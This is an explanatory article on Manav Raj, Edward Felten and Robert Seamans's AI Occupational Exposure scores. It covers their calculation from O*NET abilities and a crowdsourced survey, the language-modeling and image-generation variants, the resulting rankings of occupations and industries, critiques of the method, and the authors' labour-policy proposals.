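# Manav Raj's measures of occupational exposure to language models and AI

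## Manav Raj and the idea of occupational exposure

Manav Raj is an assistant professor of management at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. With Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Robert Seamans, a management scholar at New York University, he has built a family of scores that rank occupations by how closely the abilities they require relate to what artificial intelligence (AI) does. The three published a first version in 2018 and the main version, the AI Occupational Exposure score (AIOE), in 2021. In March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, they adapted the AIOE to language modeling, the branch of AI behind chatbots. The scores do not measure whether AI takes over the work or helps the worker do it.

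Most of Raj's research is about firms rather than workers. According to the Wharton School's profile *Manav Raj*, he studies how firms differ in their response to digital transformation and why some gain more from it than others. For example, he has studied how delivery apps affected restaurants and how the spread of broadband affected physical shops. In his curriculum vitae, Raj (2024) lists an economics degree from Dartmouth, about two years at a consulting firm, and a doctorate from New York University's Stern School of Business. He completed the doctorate in 2023, the year after he started at Wharton. Seamans co-chaired his dissertation committee.

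Raj's dissertation dealt with competition on digital platforms. He worked on exposure at the same time, and an early draft of that work dates from December 2017, his first year as a doctoral student. Felten, Raj and Seamans share credit for the method. In *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023), they list their names alphabetically and note that they contributed equally.

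### Estimating effects before they show up

In the 2010s, economists wanted to know which jobs AI would affect, but they had almost nothing to observe. Few firms used AI, no public dataset recorded which ones did, and employment statistics show a change only after it has happened. Researchers could, however, take existing records of AI's capabilities and of what jobs involve, and look for overlap between them.

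Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne made the most famous attempt, first circulated in 2013. According to Fossen and Sorgner's *Mapping the Future of Occupations* (2019), technology experts judged how susceptible 71 occupations were to automation over the next twenty years. Frey and Osborne then trained an algorithm on those judgments to classify the remaining occupations by their job requirements, particularly how much they called for things machines did badly, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They concluded that about 47 percent of US employment was at high risk.

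Frey and Osborne's estimate of the share of jobs at high risk varied widely with the country and the method. Felten, Raj and Seamans reviewed the follow-up studies in *Linking Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Skills, Occupations, and Industries* (2017), the draft of their first paper. Other researchers applied Frey and Osborne's results to Germany and got 59 percent, and to Finland and got 35.7 percent. An OECD study put the US share at only 9 percent. It kept Frey and Osborne's view of which tasks machines could do, but analysed individual workers instead of occupations because people with the same job title often do different tasks.

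Later researchers measured something narrower than the probability that a job would disappear. Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock (2018) scored work tasks for their suitability for machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data, and found susceptible occupations at every wage level. Michael Webb (2020) compared the wording of AI patents with the wording of job tasks, so a job scores high if AI patents describe tasks like those its workers do. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, used both measures alongside an early version of the Felten, Raj and Seamans score and called the three "different but complementary".

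### What "exposure" means

Raj, Felten and their colleagues use "exposure" to mean how closely the abilities an occupation requires relate to what AI does. They explain that they chose the term to stay "agnostic" about the effects, which could be substitution (AI doing work in place of a person) or augmentation (AI helping a person do it).

Raj and his coauthors use the telemarketer as an example. Software could feed a customer's replies into a language model during the call and give the telemarketer a tailored prompt for what to say next, or a bot could make the call. The occupation's exposure is the same in both cases because it draws on the same abilities (following speech, speaking clearly, finding the right words). Other features of the occupation determine which outcome occurs, presumably ones like cost, regulation and whether customers will put up with talking to a machine.

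Because of this neutrality, an occupation's score does not show whether its jobs are safe, and two occupations with equal scores may have opposite outcomes. But anyone who builds a measure of replacement has to assume when AI automates work and when it augments it, which researchers have not settled. In the abstract of a 2024 article, reproduced by the Wharton School, the three authors still described this question as unanswered for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images.

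Fossen and Sorgner compared the 2018 exposure scores of 751 occupations with Frey and Osborne's estimates of replacement risk and found a correlation of −0.48. Occupations close to AI's recent progress tended to be ones that Frey and Osborne had rated as fairly safe. Airline pilots, air traffic controllers, surgeons and physicians all had 2018 scores more than three standard deviations above the average, but a low to moderate risk of replacement. Fossen and Sorgner treated the 2018 score as an indicator of jobs that technology transforms without necessarily replacing the worker. This is their own interpretation, since the score that Felten, Raj and Seamans created does not distinguish workers whom AI helps from workers whom it replaces.

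Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), in *AI and Jobs*, rank occupations with the AIOE, which does not count tasks, yet they explain exposure in terms of tasks. They say that the more of an occupation's tasks AI can perform, the more exposed the worker is. That explanation would be right for several other measures.

### Abilities and tasks

The distinction comes from O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a database in which the US Department of Labor describes more than 800 occupations. O*NET describes each occupation in several ways, including by tasks, which are the things people in the job do, and by abilities, which are the capacities they need to do them. It uses the same list of 52 abilities for every occupation, ranging from oral comprehension and inductive reasoning to arm-hand steadiness. Professional job analysts rate how important each ability is to an occupation and how prevalent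 it is there.

The telemarketer's job can be described by its tasks or by the abilities it requires. The tasks are to deliver a sales script, answer questions about the product and record the order. They require a good deal of oral expression, oral comprehension and speech clarity, and very little arm-hand steadiness.

The main advantage of measuring exposure through abilities is that it requires fewer judgments. Every occupation is a different mix of the same 52 abilities, so a researcher needs to judge only how each kind of AI relates to each ability, a few hundred judgments in all, and can then use O*NET's ratings to calculate exposure for each occupation. A researcher who starts from tasks has to judge many thousands of them. Using abilities also makes it possible to register exposure in tasks for which nobody has yet built an AI system, because those tasks may rely on abilities that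 AI already affects.

Scoring occupations by the abilities they require loses detail about the work itself. A judge and a telemarketer both rely on oral comprehension, but a system that understands speech well might do much of a sales call and be of little use in running a courtroom. Two occupations with identical ability ratings would get identical scores, however different their daily work was.

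### The first version and its check

The first score was backward-looking. *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2018) estimated which occupational descriptions had changed the most because of AI advances between 2010 and 2015. Georgieff and Hyee, who later adapted this early measure for other countries, describe it in *Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (2022) as the degree to which occupations rely on the abilities in which AI has made the most progress.

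In the December 2017 draft, Felten and colleagues laid out the procedure in full:

- They took data on AI progress from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation that was tracking results in sixteen categories of AI. A category could contain several metrics (image recognition had eight), so they put these on a common scale, measured progress on each with a logarithmic function of the error rate, and combined the results into one slope per category.
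- They linked the sixteen categories to the 52 O*NET abilities with a matrix. A number of computer science PhD students supplied judgments for it, and the authors added their own best estimates.
- For each occupation they weighted the effect on every ability by its prevalence and importance in the job, then added up. To get from occupations to industries, they weighted again by how common each occupation is in the industry.

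The resulting number has no natural unit, so it is useful only for comparing occupations. Raj and his coauthors called the matrix "rudimentary" and said they hoped to replace it with a proper survey of experts.

The slopes strongly affect the results. Real-time video games had the steepest slope, at 0.2710, followed by image recognition at 0.2300 and reading comprehension at 0.1890. Language modeling had a slope of 0.0127, about a twentieth of the figure for video games. Seven of the sixteen categories, including conversation and writing computer programs, had a slope of zero. The Foundation had little or no information on past progress in these categories, and the authors treated missing information as no progress.

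This partly explains a ranking that looks odd now. The ten occupations with the highest scores included airline pilots (first), physicists, surgeons and air traffic controllers. Telemarketers had the second-lowest score, above only models. The draft also simulates advances in one category of AI while the others stand still. Telemarketers are the least affected occupation when the advance is in image recognition or video games, the two categories with the steepest slopes, but they are not among the bottom ten when it is in speech recognition. Their low position in 2017 was therefore probably due less to the job than to which branches of AI had a record of fast progress. In the 2023 version, which counts only language modeling and uses a different matrix, telemarketers rank first.

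To check the score, the authors looked for independent evidence that occupations had changed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that keeps the official definitions of occupations, had last updated them in 2010 and by 2016 had decided which ones to rewrite for the 2018 edition. The authors reasoned that if AI had changed the high-scoring occupations over those years, their definitions should have been more likely to need an update.

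As expected, occupations with higher scores were more likely to have an update scheduled, but only slightly. Three of the ten occupations with the highest scores had one scheduled (airline pilots, commercial pilots and surgeons), compared with none of the ten with the lowest. Across all occupations, the correlation between the score and a scheduled update was 0.0735, with a p-value of 0.0412, so chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about four times in a hundred. The correlation is statistically significant by the usual threshold but very weak, accounting for about half of one percent of the variation, partly because a yes-or-no outcome seldom yields large correlations. A more serious problem is that the Bureau can rewrite a definition for reasons unrelated to AI, and it is hard to think what AI had done to surgery or flying by 2015 that would have called for new wording.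 The check gives some reason to think that the score is not pure noise, but it supports little beyond that.

The draft's second comparison is with employment and wages from 2010 to 2016. Felten and colleagues found no significant correlation with employment and a negative correlation with wages (−0.1682), and they warned against reading much into either. Their caution was justified, because *The Occupational Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2019), which used a revised measure, found a small positive change in wages on average.

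A score based on measured past progress is of limited use for looking ahead, because it can be no better than the record of that progress and favours whichever branches of AI moved fast in the years it covers. The one-category-at-a-time simulations had already suggested an alternative, since they needed only a supposed advance and the links between AI and abilities. For the AIOE, in 2021, Felten and colleagues dropped the slopes. They describe the newer score as giving equal weight to ten AI applications, however fast each had advanced, and using a crowdsourced survey in place of the PhD students' matrix. The ten are the nine applications that had a slope above zero in the 2017 draft, plus instrumental track recognition, a task in the analysis of music. Because the score no longer depended on progress in a particular period, researchers could apply it to advances still to come.

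## How the exposure scores are calculated

In *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (*Strategic Management Journal*, 2021), Felten, Raj and Seamans score each of the 52 O*NET abilities for how strongly it relates to AI. An occupation's AIOE is the average of those scores, weighted toward the abilities that matter most in that occupation and put on a common scale.

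Few other researchers begin with abilities. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, reviewed 19 studies of AI's impact on work for the programme that maintains O*NET. Eleven of the studies began with job tasks and four with job postings. Only four drew on abilities or skills, including the AIOE article and two studies that reuse scores by Felten, Raj and Seamans.

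### The ten applications and the survey

The ten AI applications come from the Electronic Frontier Foundation's progress tracker and fall into four groups:

- games: abstract strategy games such as chess, and real-time video games
- still images: recognising objects, answering questions about a picture, and generating pictures
- language: reading comprehension, language modeling, translation and speech recognition
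- music: recognising instrumental tracks

The Foundation's definition of language modeling is short: "The ability to model, predict, or mimic human language."

The tracker became less active after 2017, so the list reflects the field around that time. It leaves out conversation and computer programming. By 2022, Georgieff and Hyee listed computer programming among the areas with particularly impressive recent advances. Felten and colleagues accept that the list is not comprehensive, but after talking to experts in the field, they judged that it covered the most likely and most common uses.

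They then needed a relatedness score for each of the 520 pairings of an application with an ability. To get these scores, they surveyed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Georgieff and Hyee describe the survey behind the 2019 version of the measure, which had nine applications. For each application, 200 workers said whether it could be used for a given ability (whether image recognition could be used for peripheral vision, for example). The relatedness score is the share who said yes, so if 120 of the 200 said yes, the score is 0.6.

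A relatedness score of 0.6 means that 60 percent of respondents saw a use for the application, not that AI can do 60 percent of what the ability involves. An application that helps slightly with an ability can score as high as one that does nearly everything, if as many people say yes. Respondents were also not asked whether the application would help a worker or replace one.

With 200 respondents, the standard error of a relatedness score is at most about 3.5 percentage points. This sampling error probably matters less than whether gig workers can judge the question at all.

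### From abilities to occupations

Let $x_{ij}$ be the relatedness score between application $i$ and ability $j$. The exposure of ability $j$ is the sum of its ten relatedness scores:

$$A_j = \sum_{i=1}^{10} x_{ij}$$

The article uses the notation $A_{ij}$, but the sum runs over $i$, so the result depends only on the ability. $A_j$ can range from 0 to 10. An ability with a relatedness score of 0.5 for every application has an exposure of 5.

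The next step brings in O*NET's ratings. For each occupation $k$, $L_{jk}$ is the prevalence of ability $j$, which O*NET calls its level, and $I_{jk}$ is its importance. The score is

$$\text{AIOE}_k = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{52} A_j \, L_{jk} \, I_{jk}}{\sum_{j=1}^{52} L_{jk} \, I_{jk}}$$

The product $L_{jk} I_{jk}$ is the weight of the ability in the occupation. For chief executives, O*NET rates oral comprehension at 4.5 for importance and 4.88 for prevalence, which gives a weight of about 22. Static strength has an importance of 1 and a prevalence of 0, so its weight is zero. How closely AI relates to static strength therefore has no effect on the score for chief executives.

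Felten and colleagues divide each rating by the maximum of its scale so that prevalence and importance count equally. This doesn't change the AIOE, because the same constants appear in the numerator and denominator and cancel. The two ratings are highly correlated, and Felten and colleagues get largely the same scores using either one alone.

Here is a small example with two applications, two abilities and two occupations. All the numbers in it are invented.

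| | Oral comprehension | Arm-hand steadiness |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness to language modeling | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Relatedness to image recognition | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Ability exposure $A_j$ | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Weight for telemarketers | 20 | 2 |
| Weight for dentists | 20 | 20 |

For telemarketers, the weighted sum is 1.0 × 20 + 0.4 × 2 = 20.8. Dividing by the total weight of 22 gives about 0.95. For dentists, the weighted sum is 1.0 × 20 + 0.4 × 20 = 28, and dividing by 40 gives 0.70.

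The real calculation uses the May 2020 release of O*NET and starts with 832 occupations. Felten and colleagues average some closely related occupations to match the categories in other official data, which leaves 774. Finally, they standardize the scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so the average occupation scores 0 and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above average. Many occupations have negative scores, but Felten and colleagues point out that this does not mean negative exposure.

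### Why the authors divide by total weight

In the invented example, dentists have the larger weighted sum, but telemarketers have the larger average. The order of surgeons and physicists reverses in the same way in the real data. By weighted sum, surgeons rank third of all occupations, at 3.28 standard deviations above the mean, and physicists rank fourth, at 3.14. By average, physicists rank 61st, at 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, and surgeons rank 387th, at 0.05 below.

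Surgeons fall so far because they need abilities of every type: cognitive, physical, psychomotor (such as finger dexterity) and sensory. Physicists rely heavily on a smaller, mostly cognitive set. A plain sum grows with the number of abilities an occupation needs, so it overstates the exposure of occupations that need many. The 2018 score lacked this division, which is probably another reason, besides the slopes, why surgeons ranked near the top that year.

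I think the division is sensible, but as well as correcting a bias, it changes what the score measures. Dentists in the example listen as much as telemarketers do, and AI is equally related to listening in both jobs. Dentists score lower only because they also need steady hands. The score therefore suits a reader who wants to know how much of an occupation's mix of abilities is closely related to AI. A reader wondering whether AI could matter to a surgeon's diagnoses could easily misread it, because the surgeon's physical abilities lower the average.

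### Industries and places

The AI Industry Exposure score (AIIE) is the average AIOE of the people who work in an industry. If $E_{km}$ is the number of workers in occupation $k$ in industry $m$, then

$$\text{AIIE}_m = \frac{\sum_k E_{km} \, \text{AIOE}_k}{\sum_k E_{km}}$$

If three quarters of an industry's workers are in an occupation that scores 1 and the rest are in one that scores −1, the industry's AIIE is 0.5. Felten and colleagues use 2019 employment and a fairly detailed official industry classification, which separates legal services from accounting, for example.

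For the AI Geographic Exposure score (AIGE), they average again, this time across the industries in a county or state. With $E_{mg}$ as the number of workers in industry $m$ in area $g$,

$$\text{AIGE}_g = \frac{\sum_m E_{mg} \, \text{AIIE}_m}{\sum_m E_{mg}}$$

Because the AIGE is built from industry scores, it does not reflect local differences in the mix of occupations within an industry. If two counties have equal shares of insurance employment, insurance adds the same amount to both scores, even if one county has the head offices and the other the call centres. A researcher with staff records can avoid this problem by averaging the AIOE directly over the occupations in each firm, as Raj and his coauthors suggest for studies of firms.

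### The language-modeling version

For the 2023 version, Felten and colleagues changed only the sum over applications. They gave each application a weight, $\alpha_i$:

$$A_j = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \alpha_i \, x_{ij}$$

In the 2021 score, every $\alpha_i$ is 1. In the language-modeling AIOE, $\alpha_i$ is still 1 for language modeling but 0 for the other nine applications, so an ability's exposure is its relatedness to language modeling. The O*NET weights and the division are unchanged. In the invented example, telemarketers would get (0.8 × 20 + 0.1 × 2) / 22, or about 0.74, and dentists (0.8 × 20 + 0.1 × 20) / 40, or 0.45. A month later, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023) also applied their method to image generation in *Occupational Heterogeneity in Exposure to Generative AI*.

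The language-modeling scores correlate at 0.979 with the original AIOE, so the two sets share about 96 percent of their variation. A typical occupation's two scores differ by roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. That is enough to reorder occupations with similar scores, and only four of the twenty highest-scoring occupations in 2021 are also in the top twenty for language modeling.

The correlation is so high because survey respondents tied all the applications most strongly to the same kinds of ability, cognitive and sensory, as Felten and colleagues report in the 2021 article. Counting one application instead of ten therefore barely changes the main division, between cognitive and physical work. The language-modeling AIOE is less of a new measurement than its name suggests, and mainly adds a finer ordering of white-collar occupations.

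### Objections and the authors' checks

Some researchers distrust the survey. Fenoaltea, Mazzilli and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the money*, object that ratings by experts or crowds can be subjective and hard to reproduce. Felten and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They checked the matrix of relatedness scores using only respondents with graduate degrees, or with degrees in computer science or engineering, and found that it remained consistent. (They describe this check and the others in words in the article and leave the details to an online appendix.)

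This is decent evidence that a lack of education did not drive the answers. It is weaker evidence that the answers are right, since Mechanical Turk respondents with engineering degrees may share the other respondents' misconceptions about, for example, what language modeling is. The authors have published the matrix, so anyone who doubts the ratings can substitute their own and rerun the calculation.

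Equal weighting is also open to challenge because how much each branch of AI counts depends on how the Foundation happened to divide the field. Still images, for example, count three times as much as music. Felten and colleagues chose equal weights for simplicity and to avoid arbitrary decisions, and they acknowledge that some applications overlap, such as image recognition and answering questions about images.

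Raj and his coauthors reply that other sets of applications produce largely the same scores. The 0.979 correlation supports this, because it comes from dropping nine of the ten applications, which is about the most drastic change possible. I find this convincing for the ranking as a whole, but much less so for comparisons among the highest-scoring jobs.

Summing across applications also assumes that each one affects an ability separately. Real products often combine applications. A voice assistant, for example, needs both speech recognition and language modeling, and may be useful for things that neither could do alone. Felten and colleagues call this a limitation and say that modeling the many possible interactions would be infeasible.

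To check the AIOE against evidence from outside the method, they used job postings and found a strong positive correlation between an occupation's AIOE and the use of AI skills within it. Georgieff and Hyee illustrate a problem with this comparison using the example of an insurance company. If the company wanted AI to take over or improve some of its clerks' work, it would hire AI professionals to build or install the system, and would not necessarily look for clerks with AI skills. Postings therefore show which occupations employers want AI skills in, and these may differ from the occupations whose work AI affects. The correlation makes it less likely that the AIOE is arbitrary, but it does not directly test exposure.

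The last check looked at whether the scores change as the Department of Labor updates O*NET's descriptions of occupations. Felten and colleagues found that the scores were relatively consistent over short to medium periods. This helps researchers compare studies from different years. It also suggests that if AI changes what jobs require, revisions to O*NET will change the scores only slowly.

### Why better models leave the scores unchanged

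The survey is older than ChatGPT. Georgieff and Hyee trace the matrix to the 2019 working paper, which Felten and colleagues first posted in May of that year. The journal article appeared in May 2021. Felten and colleagues reused the crowdsourced matrix when they built the language-modeling version in 2023, so that version is based on what gig workers thought language modeling could be used for before most people had tried a capable chatbot.

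Nor can a researcher bring the language-modeling score up to date by raising the weight on language modeling. Suppose that models became $c$ times as capable and the researcher set the weight to $c$ instead of 1. Every ability's exposure would be $c$ times as large, and so would every occupation's score, the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$. Standardizing would then give

$$\frac{c \, \text{AIOE}_k - c \, \mu}{c \, \sigma} = \frac{\text{AIOE}_k - \mu}{\sigma}$$

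which is the score the occupation had before. In the ten-application version a larger weight on language modeling would have some effect, but even an enormous one would only turn the AIOE into the language-modeling AIOE, with its correlation of 0.979.

This is a problem for ranking occupations only if AI improves unevenly, for example if models have improved far more at deductive reasoning than at memorisation. Even progress would leave the order unchanged. To capture uneven progress, someone would have to run the survey again or add data on progress. A later index, the DAIOE, uses progress data. According to its website, *ai exposure daioe*, its makers track the best results on AI benchmarks each year, link them to the 52 abilities through an early matrix by Felten, Raj and Seamans, and add up the annual changes since 2010. The index grows as AI improves, but it still relies on old judgments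 about which abilities each application relates to.

Like the 2018 score, the AIOE is useful only for comparing occupations. Physicists' score of 1.35, for example, does not measure the share of their work that AI affects. Fenoaltea and colleagues blur this distinction by describing existing exposure measures, including the AIOE, as the share of an occupation's tasks or abilities that AI could substitute. Georgieff and Hyee are more careful, saying that the index they adapted from the 2019 version indicates relative exposure and that its values have no other meaningful interpretation.

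The same caution applies to comparing an occupation's two scores. The average is set to 0 in both versions, so a higher score for language modeling than for AI in general means only that the occupation is further above the average when language modeling is the only application counted. It does not mean that language models affect the job more than AI as a whole does.

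## Which jobs and workers score highest, and what the authors conclude

White-collar jobs rank highest on every version of the score, but their order depends heavily on which AI applications are counted. Genetic counselors rank first on the AIOE, telemarketers on the language-modeling AIOE and interior designers on the image-generation version. Seamans (2024) shows the two generative rankings side by side in *Occupational Exposure to AI*, a slide presentation for business economists. The table adds the 2021 AIOE ranking. "Postsecondary" teachers teach at colleges and universities.

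| Rank | AIOE (2021) | Language modeling (2023) | Image generation (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Genetic counselors | Telemarketers | Interior designers |
| 2 | Financial examiners | English teachers, postsecondary | Architects |
| 3 | Actuaries | Foreign language teachers, postsecondary | Chemical engineers |
| 4 | Purchasing agents | History teachers, postsecondary | Art directors |
| 5 | Budget analysts | Law teachers, postsecondary | Astronomers |
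| 6 | Judges | Philosophy and religion teachers, postsecondary | Mechanical drafters |
| 7 | Procurement clerks | Sociology teachers, postsecondary | Mining and geological engineers |
| 8 | Accountants and auditors | Political science teachers, postsecondary | Civil engineers |

### Which abilities raise a score

Felten and colleagues attribute most of the variation in the 2021 scores to cognitive abilities. They compare surgeons with slaughterers. Both need steady hands and deft fingers, but surgeons also need deductive and inductive reasoning and problem sensitivity (noticing that something is wrong). Surgeons score close to the average occupation, while slaughterers have the tenth-lowest score.

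Sensory abilities, which in O*NET include hearing and speech as well as sight, come next. Cognitive abilities make up 80 percent of what accountants and mathematical technicians each require, weighted by importance and level, compared with 56.8 percent in the median occupation. Yet accountants are at the 99th percentile of exposure and mathematical technicians are at the 68th. Sensory abilities make up 90.6 percent of the noncognitive requirements for accountants but only 52.6 percent for technicians, so physical and psychomotor abilities account for about 2 percent of an accountant's total requirements and about 9 percent of a technician's. Felten and colleagues attribute the whole gap in exposure to this difference, though the two jobs may also differ in which cognitive abilities they use.

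Dancers had the lowest score in 2021, followed by fitness trainers and aerobics instructors, helpers to painters and plasterers, workers who place steel reinforcing bars, and textile pressers. Manual jobs score low partly because Felten and colleagues wanted to isolate AI from robotics and autonomous vehicles. Heavy-truck drivers, for example, rank 724th of 774 on the language-modeling AIOE, which doesn't account for driverless trucks.

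### From genetic counselors to telemarketers

When Felten and colleagues counted only language modeling, jobs that rely on talking and writing rose in the exposure ranking, while those that rely on numbers fell. Fourteen of the top twenty occupations are postsecondary teachers, compared with one in 2021. Actuaries dropped from 3rd to 132nd, accountants from 8th to 128th and mathematicians from 9th to 140th. This is probably because survey respondents connected language modeling more with understanding and producing language than with mathematical reasoning.

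Genetic counselors fell only to 42nd. Eckhardt and Goldschlag describe them as assessing the risk of inherited conditions using gene panels and family histories. West Virginia University's *Genetic Counselors* lists information ordering, problem sensitivity, written expression, speech recognition and speech clarity among the abilities they need. An occupation with that mix scores high on either version. Financial examiners, who check records for compliance with financial law, fell further, to 74th.

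Telemarketers score highest, at 1.926, because their work is almost entirely talking, so few unrelated abilities lower their average. Retail salespersons spend the day persuading customers too, but they also have to stand, carry and handle goods, and they rank 308th, at 0.357.

The next three scores are 1.857 for English teachers, 1.814 for foreign language teachers and 1.813 for history teachers, all at the postsecondary level. Among teachers of younger pupils the scores decline with the age of the class:

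- middle school teachers: 1.284
- elementary school teachers: 1.017
- kindergarten teachers: 0.653
- preschool teachers: 0.322

Looking after small children takes more physical effort, which lowers the average. University nursing teachers (0.744) score far below English teachers, presumably because teaching nursing also involves manual work.

Felten and colleagues observe that the high ranks in education fit the many news stories in early 2023 about ChatGPT's effects on assignments, cheating and teaching materials. These stories are weak support for the ranking, because secondary school teachers face the same problems with homework but rank only 114th, and the calculation uses no information about homework.

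### Ranks that readers may not expect

Several occupations that people commonly associate with chatbots rank well below philosophy teachers:

| Occupation | Rank of 774 | Language-modeling AIOE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 78 | 1.352 |
| Writers and authors | 138 | 1.170 |
| Customer service representatives | 163 | 1.076 |
| Computer programmers | 180 | 1.025 |
| Data entry keyers | 343 | 0.172 |

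The language-modeling version of the measure leaves out machine translation, so that application adds nothing to the scores of interpreters and translators. Including it might not raise their ranking much, because it would count only through general abilities such as oral comprehension, which hundreds of occupations share.

Writers' scores have a similar problem, because written expression is only one of 52 abilities and a writer probably relies less on speech than a lecturer does. Reporters, who write but also interview people, rank 45th.

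The list of abilities has no entry for writing code, so programmers' scores reflect general abilities like deductive reasoning. Respondents also had little reason to think of code, because the Electronic Frontier Foundation's definition of language modeling mentions only "human language".

Data entry keyers rank fairly low, even though they seem like obvious candidates for automation, because their work requires quick, accurate fingers, and psychomotor abilities lower the average. Word processors and typists also rank fairly low, at 286th.

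The gap of 0.85 standard deviations between customer service representatives and telemarketers is harder to explain, because both spend much of the day talking to customers. The formula and the relatedness scores are the same for both occupations, so the whole gap must come from O*NET's ratings of the abilities each one needs. Those ratings are the first thing to check if the gap seems too large.

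Ranks also exaggerate some differences. The score falls by only 0.35 between 20th and 100th place. Programmers rank 180th but are still in the top quarter of occupations, about one standard deviation above the average. Data entry keyers are close to the average.

### Industries and places

Legal services is the industry most exposed to language modeling, followed by securities and commodities, and then insurance agencies and brokerages. In the 2021 ranking, securities came first, accounting second and legal services fourth. Accounting fell to ninth in the language-modeling ranking, which is consistent with the drop in accountants' own score.

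The industry ranking changed much less than the occupational one. Seventeen of the top twenty industries appear on both lists, compared with four of the top twenty occupations, because an industry employs many occupations and the rises and falls in their scores partly cancel out. The three new industries on the list are business support services (which include call centres), travel arrangement and junior colleges. Felten and colleagues emphasise the rise of higher education. University teachers dominate the occupational list, but universities are not among the top twenty industries, probably because they also employ cleaners, cooks, technicians and groundskeepers.

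At the bottom in 2021 were support activities for crop production, services to buildings and dwellings, and contractors who build foundations and exteriors.

The county map in the 2021 article shows higher exposure in cities than in the countryside, particularly from Boston to Washington and around San Francisco Bay. Iowa is mostly rural but also has a number of highly exposed counties. The authors leave the reasons to later research.

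### Exposure and pay

To see how exposure relates to pay, Felten and colleagues matched 708 occupations to official wage data for 2021. They sorted the occupations by language-modeling score into 20 bins of about 35 occupations each, and plotted each bin's average exposure against its wages. Pay rose with exposure, whether they used mean or median wages. They called this "perhaps not surprising", given that the most exposed occupations are white-collar.

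Pay varies widely among occupations with similar scores, which these averages don't show. Telemarketers and judges are both in the top bin, though judges earn several times as much. Surgeons, dentists and airline pilots are well paid and score below average.

Binning also makes a relationship look tighter than it is. Suppose the correlation between exposure and pay across individual occupations were 0.5, so that exposure accounted for a quarter of the variation in pay. Averaging 35 occupations would divide the variance of the unexplained part by 35 and leave the explained part almost intact. The correlation across the bins would then be roughly

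$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.75/35}} \approx 0.96$$

The 0.5 is invented because Felten and colleagues call the correlation strong and statistically significant but don't give a coefficient. It still shows that 20 points can lie almost on a line even when exposure predicts any one occupation's pay poorly. The bins also hold equal numbers of occupations rather than workers, so an occupation with few workers counts as much as one with many.

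The general pattern does not depend on the bins. Eckhardt and Goldschlag divided occupations into fifths by AIOE and found that workers in the most exposed fifth earn more than those in the least exposed fifth and are more likely to have a bachelor's or graduate degree.

### Image generation

No occupation is in the top twenty for both image generation and language modeling. Interior designers rank first for image generation but 218th for language modeling, and architects rank second for image generation but 265th for language modeling. Both jobs require people to picture how things will look and fit together, and respondents evidently linked image generation to that kind of ability.

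The list includes art directors, graphic designers and animators, as most people would expect, but also astronomers, mathematicians and, in 15th place, air traffic controllers. Controllers have to keep track of where aircraft are in space, and the score counts that ability regardless of what the worker uses it for, even though image generators have no obvious use in a control tower. The occupation that covers painters, sculptors and illustrators is not in the top twenty, although image generators produce illustrations. This is probably again because artists need manual skill, which lowers their average.

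The industry list in Seamans's slides begins with architecture and engineering, specialized design, and accounting. Eleven of its twenty industries are also in the top twenty for language modeling. So at the industry level, much the same office work is most exposed to both kinds of generative AI.

### Education, creativity, sex and race

In their April 2023 follow-up, Felten and colleagues concluded that highly educated, highly paid, white-collar occupations may be the most exposed to generative AI. They found that exposure rises with the education an occupation requires and with the importance of creative abilities to the work. Exposure is also higher in occupations with larger shares of women, White workers or Asian workers, and lower in those with larger shares of Black or Hispanic workers.

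The correlation with creativity partly results from how the score is calculated. The 52 abilities in the score include creative ones, such as coming up with original ideas. If respondents linked these closely to generative AI, occupations that rely on them will automatically score high. The correlation therefore reflects respondents' views of creative abilities and adds little independent evidence about creative jobs.

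In Eckhardt and Goldschlag's AIOE figures, men and women are almost equally represented in the most exposed fifth of occupations, but 70 percent of workers in the least exposed fifth are men. So for AI in general, the difference between the sexes comes mainly from the number of men in physical jobs with low exposure, and much less from any concentration of women in highly exposed jobs. The same may well be true of the generative scores.

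All these comparisons take one characteristic at a time. Race, sex, education and pay are related in the US labor market, so the charts cannot show whether race or sex matters apart from schooling. The scores also describe occupations, so a woman and a man in the same occupation have the same score even if they do different work. Linking the scores to records of individual people shows in more detail who holds the exposed jobs. A Federal Reserve (2025) note does this for college graduates, using a national survey to compare majors, demographic groups and types of institution.

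Lower exposure would make Black and Hispanic workers less likely to share in the gains if AI mostly helps people in exposed occupations, but less likely to lose their jobs if it mostly replaces them. The effect on income inequality is also uncertain. Economists have long argued that recent technologies raised the productivity of educated workers most, which widened the gap in pay. Generative AI could widen that gap further by making lawyers and analysts more productive, or narrow it by making them easier to replace.

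### The policy argument

The three authors base their advice to governments on this uncertainty. In April 2023 they argued that government can play an important role in helping people adapt, because generative AI was spreading fast and reaching many occupations and groups unevenly. In 2024 they proposed that statistical agencies find out how firms use generative AI and that labor policy be broad and flexible, at least at first.

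The authors want agencies and academic researchers to work out when AI automates work and when it augments it. They suggest adding questions about generative AI to the Annual Business Survey, which already has some about AI and robots. They also suggest that agencies work with private companies to get data closer to real time.

The authors don't want labor policy to wait for the results, but they advise against aiming it at particular occupations or groups in the meantime, because the ranking doesn't show whether AI will replace workers or help them. Retraining telemarketers, for example, would make sense if bots took over the calls, but might be a waste if live prompts made telemarketers better at selling.

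The authors support public funding for training because firms, especially small ones, tend to train too little when the workers they teach may leave for a competitor. They point to South Carolina, which gives tax credits to companies that hire apprentices, and propose extending apprenticeships beyond the building trades and manufacturing to jobs that need digital skills. They also propose removing barriers to changing jobs, such as non-compete agreements and some licensing rules.

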